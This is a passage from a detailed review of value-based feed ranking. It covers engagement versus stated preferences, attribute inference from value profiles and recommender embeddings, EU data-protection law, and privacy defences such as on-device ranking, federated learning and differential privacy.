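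A platform can make this mistake even when it wants its users to be happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume it does. They point out that a browser extension would make the same mistake if it re-ranked a feed using only the user's activity. They also assume that people correctly predict whether a visit will be worth it. Someone who always underestimates how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

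Users can try to correct a feed by skipping items, but this is hard. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who control whether they start an item but not how long they then spend on it. Suppose Maya spends ten minutes on celebrity videos once she starts, and four on the cooking lessons she prefers. A recommender that maximises viewing time will favour the celebrity videos unless she starts fewer than 40% of them. Each time she skips one, she gives up a little enjoyment now, so skipping is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali found that even a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to plan.

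### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, as a chronological baseline to separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices about whom to follow. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, answered questions about each, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

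Differences are in standard deviations of the answers for the chronological feed. Compared with tweets in that feed, tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also made people feel worse about their opponents (0.17). Participants wanted the engagement-based feed's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (0.18).

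The researchers built a third feed from each person's stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one.

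Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed calmer while reducing their contact with opposing groups. But when Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether tweets were hostile, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This analysis was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

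Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, but people can want a tweet that doesn't reflect their values. Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with users' stated values directly in their study of X's algorithm. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with those users' stated values. For the values that X's algorithm amplified from among those posts, the correlation was −0.15.

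Likes and reposts fit users' stated values much better than replies do. Correlations for likes and reposts ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party, while those for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that offend their values and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and the figures for people's own engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, a designer who has to infer values from behaviour would do better to start with follows and reposts than with replies.

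### What stated values get wrong

People also ask for things they won't use. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them joined Netflix when it sent DVDs by post and ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", which is nearly four hours long, then returned the disc unwatched four months later.

Their model explains why recommending only worthwhile items can fail. Each item has an enrichment score, for its lasting value to the user, and a temptation score, for its immediate appeal. Users choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for enrichment and 0.6 for temptation:

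| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic epic | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good drama series | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling on the phone | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

If the service recommends only the epic, the user scrolls on their phone instead and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the series, the user watches it and gets 6. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the user might do. Anwar and colleagues think this applies more to films and long videos than to social feeds, where people see almost every post the feed recommends.

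Stated values also depend on how a system asks for them. In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people's settings only loosely matched their questionnaire answers. A profile may also be out of date if the person has had children or changed religion since filling it in.

Some evidence also suggests that people get something from engagement-based feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. It cites a 2020 experiment in which roughly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms had seen people with such feeds return less often, even after months or years. Returning is a more deliberate choice than watching the next video, though it can also be a habit.

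Short-term behaviour can be a poor guide even to the platform's own interests. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of its penalties on low-quality content such as clickbait. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

### Four ways to combine them

The most common method is a weighted sum of predicted actions and a value score. That score can come from predicted survey answers, and five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already surveyed users about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so a value score built this way can be quite noisy.

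Suppose Maya's app predicts engagement of 0.5 for a celebrity video and 0.4 for a cooking lesson, and her request subtracts 0.3 from celebrity videos. The cooking lesson ranks first, by 0.4 to 0.2. After she watches three celebrity videos, the app raises its prediction for the next one to 0.8. Her request still subtracts 0.3, but that video now scores 0.5 and ranks first. This is useful if she has changed her mind and forgotten the setting, but if she was watching on impulse, her request no longer keeps celebrity videos below the lesson when she most needs it to.

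A designer can instead treat the request as a limit. The system first removes celebrity videos, or allows at most one in 20, and uses predicted engagement only to order what remains. The limit stays the same however many Maya watches. But labelling errors also become harder to overcome, so an excellent documentary might disappear because its subject is an actor. If she changes her mind, she has to remember to lift the limit. Limits also don't help people who never set any, which may be most users, since Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use controls over ranking in many cases.

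The third method uses behaviour only as a starting guess, which the user confirms or corrects. Maya's viewing would prompt the app to ask whether she still wants fewer celebrity videos, and her ranking would change only after she answered. If the app asks straight after a third video, she may answer on impulse. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that platforms could show people a summary of their past month and ask how well it matched their goals. They noted that many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect.

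Many users will ignore such questions. In its guidelines on protecting minors online, the European Commission (2025) cites evidence that people tend not to change default settings. If the app treats silence as agreement, most people's profiles will simply be the app's guesses, and the method will differ little from ranking by behaviour. Giving unconfirmed guesses a small weight, or letting them expire, would reduce this problem.

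The fourth method tries to separate impulsive from reflective use within users' behaviour. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) looks at when people come back instead of what they click. The model learns two vectors for each user, one for System 1 (fast, impulsive thinking) and one for System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking).

In the model, every visit temporarily raises the chance of another, and the impulsive part of this effect fades faster than the reflective part. In the main simulations, the impulsive part falls to about 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time, and the reflective part to 37%. The system estimates the impulsive and reflective vectors by comparing what someone saw on each visit with when they returned, then ranks items using only the reflective vector.

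The system does not use Maya's request. If she tends to return within hours of an evening of celebrity videos but not over the following days, the system attributes her viewing to impulse and ranks such videos lower, as she asked. If she keeps returning for weeks afterwards, it ranks them higher despite her request. To respect her request, a designer would have to add one of the other rules.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two vectors can be separated under certain assumptions, but they tested the method only on data generated by their own model. When both effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of the vectors were very poor. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Pooling data from similar users would help. The model also leaves out long-term addiction,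 in which people may keep returning however little they benefit, so its estimates of a user's values could include compulsions.

A system can also use requests to learn how to interpret other behaviour. Anwar and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with a "show me less of this" button. If people often press the button on videos they watched to the end, the system can learn that finishing such a video is weak evidence of wanting more.

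### How much authority a present request should have

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, argues that a deliberate request today should count for more than what someone did last month. Trattner asks readers to imagine spending two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. The need behind the reading has passed, even though the reading was neither compulsive nor mistaken.

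Trattner wants only some requests to be absolute. A month-long pause on a topic should last the full month, even if the user reads a related article in the meantime. A softer "show less" request can keep adapting to behaviour, provided the platform explains what the request does. In Maya's case, the app should therefore have asked whether she wanted a limit or just a lower weight. Trattner also wants controls to distinguish a subject from a source, so that someone can avoid disaster videos and still follow a local newspaper.

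In its guidelines, the European Commission advises platforms to put children's explicit signals ahead of behavioural ones. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms may use engagement signals only when this is in the child's best interests. The guidelines are voluntary, but Trattner notes that they inform how regulators judge compliance with the law. Trattner would like their emphasis on lasting effects extended to all users.

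The argument is most convincing for requests that are recent, specific and limited in time. A value profile often has none of these qualities. Someone who raised a tradition slider three years ago did so deliberately, but what they have read this month may be a better guide to what they want now. Storing a date with each value weight would let the app ask the user about old weights before relying on them.

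Requests about values are also harder to check than requests about topics. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic comes back early, and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than it would otherwise have been. An auditor could do this for disaster videos mostly by counting them, but for a request such as "less about power" the auditor would first have to decide which posts express power, and readers often disagree about that.

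## What a value profile reveals about its owner

Ranking by values requires some record of them, and other people can use that record for purposes its owner didn't intend. If Ana raises her tradition slider to see more folk music, anyone who sees the setting has a weak reason to think she is religious. Working out a private trait from data that doesn't state it is called attribute inference.

### How much values say about religion and politics

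Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle's *Values and religiosity* (2004) combined 21 samples, totalling 8,551 people from 15 countries, and correlated how religious people were with how important they considered each of Schwartz's original ten values. Religious people tended to value tradition (0.45) and conformity (0.23) more, and pleasure (−0.30), novelty (−0.26) and independence (−0.24) less. The other five correlations were weak, between −0.11 and 0.14. *Religious moral righteousness over care*, a later review of 42 samples and more than 22,000 people, found the same pattern.

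A correlation of 0.45 allows only a fair guess about one person. Suppose one person comes from the more religious half of a population and another from the less religious half. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, guessing that the one who values tradition more is the more religious one would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The guess also wouldn't identify the person's religion, since Saroglou and colleagues found that many of the correlations were similar among Christians, Jews and Muslims.

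Values predict how people vote less well. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, studied 20,464 voters and used political scientists' ratings of the parties those voters had chosen. Together, the ten values accounted for 8% of the variation in how liberal or traditional the parties were on cultural issues, 4% of the variation in their positions on economic issues, and 1% of the variation in how populist they were. In the same kind of pair test, 8% corresponds to being right about 63% of the time. The links were generally stronger among better-educated voters and in western Europe. The survey had only two or three questions per value, so a longer questionnaire might have shown stronger links.

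A long list of Facebook likes appears to be a better guide to someone's politics than 10 or 19 value scores. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted traits from the likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which in 85% of cases.

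A value profile is more sensitive than a list of interests for two other reasons. It is short and needs little interpretation, whereas a list of likes takes a trained model to interpret. It also applies outside the app that collected it, because values are supposed to hold across situations. Someone's interest in sourdough videos helps a company sell them flour, but an insurer, an employer or a political campaign could use the fact that they care about security far more than novelty to decide how to approach them.

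Values also last longer than most interests. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The correlation between people's scores at the start and the end averaged 0.44 across nine values. Much of the apparent change was probably noise in the questionnaire, since the correlation after only one year was 0.53. The order in which each person ranked the nine values was steadier, with a median correlation of 0.70. The median was lowest among Millennials, at 0.51. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which followed Germans from an average age of 21, found correlations of about 0.5 between surveys at first. By their mid to late forties, the correlation for conservation values had reached 0.72. A leaked value profile may therefore still describe its owner fairly well ten years later, and the owner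 can't simply change it like a password.

In the Dutch data, values also varied with gender, age and education. Men rated novelty and power higher than women did, and caring lower. Millennials rated novelty and pleasure much higher than the oldest generation did, and graduates rated conformity and security lower than non-graduates did. A profile therefore contains clues to several traits, including some that discrimination law protects.

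### Reading the stored profile

The most direct way to learn about a user is to read the profile itself. This requires access to where the platform stores it, which an employee, a hacker, a new owner of the company or a relative who borrows the phone would have. Anyone with that access can understand value weights and written profiles without further analysis. A written profile may state a protected trait outright, as in "more about religious festivals".

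Inferring other traits from value weights is less reliable than the psychology studies suggest, because those studies measured values with questionnaires, not feed settings. In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people's settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. If the same figure held for tradition across users, and the slider reflected religion only through the underlying value, the correlation between the slider and being religious would be about 0.45 × 0.39, or 0.18. It could be higher, since some people would raise the slider because they want religious posts.

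Profiles can also reveal people's traits by grouping them with others who share those traits. For instance, almost everyone assigned to one of Sorensen and colleagues' shared profiles was conservative. An observer who knew the politics of some members of that group could guess the politics of the rest without reading the profile.

### Classifying the learned vector

An observer who has the learned user vectors can train a classifier to predict a personal trait from them, even though a person looking at the vectors could not interpret them. The observer trains the classifier on users whose traits are already known, perhaps because they state them publicly, then applies it to everyone else.

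Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, ran this attack on three types of recommender, training the classifier on 80% of users and testing it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each group. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% with two groups and 33% with three. The table shows the range across the three recommenders before the researchers added any defence.

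| Dataset | Gender (guessing: 50%) | Age, three groups (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (film ratings) | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| Last.fm-360K (music listening) | 71–73% | 54–58% |
| LFM-2B (music listening) | 62–68% | 33–34% |

How much a vector reveals therefore depends on both the data and the trait. On LFM-2B, the classifier picked up some information about gender but none about age. Feng and colleagues measured only demographics, not values, religion or politics, and they gave the attacker the traits of four in five users, which is a generous amount of information.

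Vectors that describe items can also reveal information about people. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) studied recommenders that use a language model to turn each item's description into an embedding. Companies often share embeddings with outside firms, partly because the numbers look anonymous. The researchers tested whether an attacker who had the embeddings but not the titles could identify the film or book behind each one.

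The attacker takes titles or descriptions from another source, embeds them with the same language model, and looks for the closest match to each unlabelled embedding. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With 1,000 candidate films, random guessing would score less than 0.01. When the embeddings came from plot descriptions alone, an attacker with only a list of titles scored 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the language model. When the embeddings included titles, the score rose to 0.95 to 1.00. Books were harder to identify from descriptions alone, with scores of 0.45 to 0.69.

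The researchers then extended the attack to users. An attacker who knows how someone rated a few films, perhaps from public reviews, looks for the rating history that fits best. The histories contain embeddings in place of titles, but a few ratings were often enough to find the right person's history and learn everything else that person had rated. The main results assume that the attacker knows which language model made the embeddings, though in preliminary tests Beková and Alves could identify the right model from a set of candidates.

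This experiment tested whether people could be identified and did not measure their values or demographics. But an attacker who recovers someone's viewing history can have a language model label the values in each item, and so build a value profile for a person who never had one.

### Watching the recommendations

Some observers can see only what the system recommends. They may look over someone's shoulder, share an account with them or receive a screenshot. A browser extension that reads the page can collect far more.

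Recommendations can reveal traits because tastes differ between groups. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 630 people. With other genres held equal, the odds of being a man were 5.4 times as high for respondents who strongly liked action films as for those who didn't like them at all.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer users' traits from lists of 20 recommended items. At first, the observer had only the lists and the traits of some other users. In the most favourable version, the observer also had the item descriptions and 90% of other users' viewing histories. The paper's headline result is 76% accuracy for gender on MovieLens-1M. This is only slightly better than always answering "male", which would be right about 72% of the time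 because 4,331 of the 6,040 people in the dataset are men. The table makes the same comparison for age and occupation, assuming that the test users had the same mix as the whole dataset.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Best result from the list alone | Best result with other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age (7 groups) | 35% | 35% | 47% |
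| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 13% | 21% |

Predictions from the list alone were no more accurate than always guessing the largest group. The list may still have contained some information, since a program that correctly identifies some women but mistakes some men for women can score the same as one that always answers "male". The extra data improved accuracy, mostly for age. Zhang and Liu conclude that recommendation lists expose personal traits, but their MovieLens figures support this mainly for observers who know a great deal about other users. The traits were again demographic, and the recommender was an ordinary one.

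A feed ranked by value weights could reveal more, because its order follows directly from the profile. User A's feed showed an appeal for a sick friend, then a nurse's award, then a cake recipe, then a founder's record sales. An observer who has the value labels and knows that A set weights only for caring (a) and achievement (b) could work out the direction of both settings from the order of the last three posts. The recipe scores 0 and ranks above the sales post, which scores 5b, so b must be negative and A asked for less achievement. The award scores 3a + 4b and ranks above the recipe, so 3a + 4b is more than 0. Since b is negative, a must be positive, which means that A asked for more caring.

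With 19 unknown weights, the observer needs many more posts, but each pair of adjacent posts in the feed adds another constraint. The observer also needs the labels, which anyone can approximate by giving the same posts and instructions to the same language model. A commercial feed would reveal less than a purely value-ranked one, because mixing predicted engagement into the score would make the weights harder to infer. Even then, the observer could improve the estimate by comparing the same person's feed over several weeks.

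### Sending text to an outside language model

Many designs send text to a language model that another company runs. That company, or anyone with access to its logs, may be able to learn about the user. What they can learn depends on the design.

If a platform labels each post once for all users, its requests to the company running the model reveal almost nothing about any one reader. A browser extension that sends the contents of one person's feed reveals which posts that person was about to see, including posts by friends who never agreed to this. Alexandria's server also requests scores only for the values the user has chosen, so the requests reveal which values matter to that user, though not whether the user wants more or less of them. The company would still have to work out which requests belong to the same person, which is harder when they all pass through one server, as Alexandria's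 do.

Written profiles expose the most because the model has to process the profile along with each post. Many times a day, the company receives the user's values in plain language together with a post.

The user's own wording may reveal things that the profile doesn't state. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as location, income and sex. Its first answer matched that of human labellers about 85% of the time, and one of its top three answers matched about 95% of the time. The clues were often incidental, such as a mention of a local traffic rule. The labellers had read the same comments, so the result shows that the model could replace a human investigator at far lower cost. It doesn't show that the model could find details a careful reader would miss. Newer models may well do better.

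That study measured demographics and personal circumstances, not values. Its users had also written many comments, while a written profile may be only a paragraph long. If posts are sent out for labelling, the method would mostly reveal traits of the people who wrote them. Anyone seeking the reader's traits would have to infer them from which posts were selected, as someone watching the recommendations does.

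### When European law treats values as sensitive data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. It doesn't cover age, gender or occupation, the traits tested in the experiments on MovieLens and Last.fm.

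"Values" are not on the list either. A written profile that says "I want more posts from my church" plainly reveals a religious belief, while a tradition weight of 0.75 only suggests that the user is more likely to hold one. Whether the weight counts as "revealing" that belief depends on how broadly courts read the word.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the definition of sensitive data broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court ruled that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because the name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation.

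Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta's combining of Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that Article 9 applies if those visits can reveal a protected trait, for example because someone uses a dating app for gay men. It applies even if the information is wrong or the company didn't want it. Another exception covers information that users have made public, but the Court ruled that visiting a site doesn't make it public. Clicking "like" does so only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that let anyone see it.

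In C-21/23 (2024), the Court extended this approach to probable inferences. It held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will be the one to take them.

The link between values and religion is looser than the link in any of these cases. A medicine is usually for the person who orders it, while a high tradition score correctly indicates religion only 71% of the time in the pair test above. A company could reasonably argue that if every correlation counted, almost all personal data would be sensitive, since even film ratings and shopping lists correlate with something. The counterargument is that a value profile describes beliefs about how to live, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "philosophical beliefs". Combining several values with other data would also strengthen the inference. A cautious designer would therefore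 treat value profiles as covered. The same article also restricts collecting data on religion or politics for fairness audits.

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, data sharing and AI (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have undone much of the effect of these rulings. The published proposal leaves out that change but includes a new exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems during their development.

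The member states announced their own position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The definition matters for learned vectors because the Commission had proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that can't realistically identify the people behind them. Under that proposal, vectors without names might not have counted as personal data for a firm that received them.

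The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned.

### Adverts and feeds without profiling

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, even if the user consents. If a value profile counts as sensitive, a platform could use it to rank posts for a user who explicitly agrees, but not to choose that user's adverts.

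Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change them. A platform that ranks by values would have to say so. If it offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Small companies are exempt from these requirements.

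Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal aspects, such as preferences or behaviour. Ranking by inferred values clearly fits that definition. It is less clear whether ranking by sliders the user has set does, because the system may just be following an instruction. A large platform would be safer offering a third option, such as a chronological feed.

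A right to a feed without profiling does little for users if the app keeps switching back to the profiled one. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram directly choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. The ruling was an interim one in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, and Meta said it would appeal.

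### Consent to stated and inferred values

For ordinary personal data, a company can sometimes rely on its own legitimate interests instead of consent. Article 9 doesn't allow this, so a recommender that handles sensitive values usually needs explicit consent, which must be informed, freely given and specific to a purpose.

Users who state their values at least know what the platform has recorded. Someone who moves a slider for tradition can see which value it controls, the number it is set to and how the feed changes. But moving the slider only asks for a different ranking. The user hasn't explicitly consented to the platform storing a sensitive trait, let alone guessing their religion or sharing the setting with a partner company. The platform should ask for consent to each of these separately and let people who refuse keep using the service.

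Consent is harder to get for inferred values because the platform has to ask before it knows what it will find. Users can't tell from a request to "personalise your experience" that the system may infer they are devout. The platform would have to name the kinds of values it looks for, the behaviour it uses and what it will do with the results. Silence doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, so showing users a guessed profile and treating no reply as agreement would not be enough. After C-252/21, a wrong guess about religion can be as sensitive as a correct one.

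Users can withdraw consent at any time. When they do, the platform can delete the setting for a value they stated. If the system inferred the value, the platform has to delete the estimate and stop the system from inferring it again from later clicks.

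## Protecting value profiles and what protection costs

A platform can't leak, sell or misuse a value profile that it never receives, so the most direct defence is to keep the profile on the user's device and rank posts there. Other defences let the platform hold some information but make it less precise, remove private traits from it or limit how much is kept. They protect against different observers, and most of them make recommendations less accurate.

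### Ranking on the user's device

Value weights are well suited to ranking on the phone. The platform labels every post once and sends the phone a few hundred posts with their 19 labels. The phone then computes the weighted sums, which takes 9,500 multiplications for 500 posts, a trivial amount of computation. Everyone gets the same labels for a given post, so the labels reveal nothing about the reader. A written profile is harder to keep private, because the phone would need its own language model to read hundreds of posts.

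Local storage protects the profile from the platform, its future owners and anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from someone who unlocks the phone. The platform still chooses which posts to send.

*PriCoRec* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar split for adverts. The cloud cuts 1,000 candidates to 100 without using private details such as age, gender or occupation, and a small model on the device then ranks those 100 using those details. The ranking on the device took less than a millisecond, and the whole process took about as long as running everything in the cloud.

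The shortlist is the weak point, because an advert that the user clicked reached the device only 48% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues leave a comparison with a fully cloud-based system to future work, so these figures don't show how much the split reduces accuracy. They improved the shortlist slightly by penalising near-duplicates. The same approach could help value-aware ranking, since a platform that doesn't know a user's values can still send a varied selection.

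In two of the three datasets, the cloud could still use people's past behaviour, which can reveal much the same traits as the details kept on the device. Platforms also usually record what users see and click. If the phone reports the order in which it showed the posts, the platform can infer the weights, so keeping the profile private also requires that the phone not report that order.

Alexandria's browser extension could hide a user's choice of values from the server by requesting all 78 labels for every post. The average participant in the library experiment set weights for about half of the values, so this would roughly double the labelling for that participant.

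### Training across devices without pooling data

Learned user vectors, unlike readable weights, require training across users, because a system can learn useful item features only from many people's choices. Federated learning trains on those choices without collecting them in one place. The server sends the current item vectors to every device. Each device adjusts them to fit its own user's choices and sends back the adjustments, but keeps the user vector and the history. The server averages the adjustments and starts another round.

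The adjustments can still reveal much of the data kept on the device. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025), users interact with only some items, so partial updates can show which ones. The size of a change can also show whether the user rated the item high or low.

In a simple dot-product recommender, an adjustment can even reveal the user vector. One training step changes an item's vector by

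learning rate × prediction error × user vector

Suppose Ana's vector is (0.9, 0.1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the prediction was 0.5 too low. Her phone uploads a change of 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) = (0.045, 0.005). The server never receives her vector, but the uploaded change reveals that her first number is nine times her second. A dot-product ranking depends only on these proportions, so the server can reproduce Ana's ranking.

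Devices can hide real items among fake ones, which may make recommendations worse, or encrypt the adjustments so that the server can read only their total, which takes more computation. Without such protection, the risk depends on the design and the attack. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) reviews attacks that use uploads to infer whether someone's data included a particular interaction, and warns that keeping data local doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. *FedCRF* (2026) reports that an attacker could recover very little about users' interactions by comparing uploaded item vectors, but this result covers only that kind of attack. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) found that uploads from traditional federated recommenders revealed little about individuals. Tailoring the model to each user improved recommendations but made uploads more revealing.

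Federated training can also reduce accuracy substantially. *Federated Semantic Residuals for Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) reports that the federated recommender PFedRec placed 16.0% of relevant beauty products in its top 50, compared with 23.8% for the centralised recommender VBPR. For films, the figures were 1.6% and 21.4%. VBPR also uses item content such as images, which probably explains part of the gap. The paper's own method narrows these gaps and makes some federated recommenders more accurate than centralised ones.

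In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a live federated recommender for 53 days with 22 participants and 8,807 titles. Users could switch between a personalised ranking and a more varied one. They changed settings 248 times and rated the controls 3.93 out of 5. This shows that a recommender can keep data local and still give users control, but the trial was too small to estimate precisely what was lost by protecting privacy.

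### Adding noise to answers

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output of a system that includes some randomness. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely under one version as under the other. The limit is 1.11 times at 0.1 and 148 times at 5, so a smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition that allows a small probability of failure.

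Randomised response is a simple way to meet the definition. Suppose Ana's phone reports whether she wants more content about tradition. It sends her true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. When epsilon is 1, the probability of sending the true answer is 73%. If the platform's earlier estimate that she wanted such content was 50%, a "yes" would raise it to only 73%.

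The platform can still learn accurate averages. If 40% of a large group want more content about tradition, about 45.4% of the group's phones will report "yes", because 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.454. Since the platform knows how often phones flip the answer, it can work back to 40%. But to rank Ana's feed it needs her own answer, and the one it receives has a 27% chance of being wrong.

A full profile makes the problem much worse because the privacy budgets for separate answers add up. If 19 answers share a total epsilon of 1, each answer gets about 0.053 and is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

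| Yes-or-no answers in the profile | Epsilon for each answer | Probability that each is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.513 |
| 78 | 0.013 | 0.503 |

On average, the platform would receive 9.75 correct answers out of 19, compared with 9.5 if the phone tossed a coin for each. Making each answer 90% reliable would take an epsilon of 2.2 per answer, or about 42 in total. The limit would then be 9¹⁹, more than a billion billion, which gives practically no protection.

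Shorter profiles therefore work better with noise. A platform could ask about the two axes of Schwartz's circle instead of all 19 values, although even those two answers would be wrong 38% of the time. Storing the profile on the user's phone avoids the trade-off for ranking, because the phone can use the exact weights and send noisy answers only for statistics. The phone should reuse the same noisy answer each time, because if it drew new noise every day, the platform could average the answers and recover the true one.

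### What noise costs in accuracy

Designers can add noise at several points. Noise added on the user's device protects users even from the platform. Noise added during training protects them from people who obtain the finished model, but the platform still holds the original data. Noise added to finished recommendations has to grow with the number of requests, which Parsarad and Wagner warn can make the output unusable. A feed that refreshes many times a day would quickly use up its privacy budget, the limit on total privacy loss.

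In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) added noise to users' recorded likes before training three kinds of recommender. They measured recall, the share of relevant items that appeared among a user's ten recommendations. The same four researchers later measured errors in predicted film ratings in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (Müllner, Kowald and colleagues, 2026). The table shows results at stated levels of epsilon.

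| Study and data | Where the noise goes | Epsilon | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsarad and Wagner, best of four recommenders | Training | About 1 | Ranking quality (NDCG) falls by less than 10% |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2026, films | Users' ratings | 1 | Rating error rises by 5% |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2026, films | Users' ratings | 0.1 | Rating error rises by 10% |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2024, films | Users' likes | 0.1 | Recall falls by at least 37% |
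| Müllner and colleagues, 2024, music | Users' likes | 0.1 | Recall falls by at least 48% |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2024, groceries | Users' likes | 0.1 | Recall falls by at least 57% |

These rows measure different things, and Parsarad and Wagner caution that the same epsilon may not give the same protection when noise is added to the data as when it is added during training. Their best result also came from one type of neural network, and the other recommenders lost more. Training with noise also took much longer. On Yelp reviews, each pass through the data took that network about 21 minutes instead of 28 seconds.

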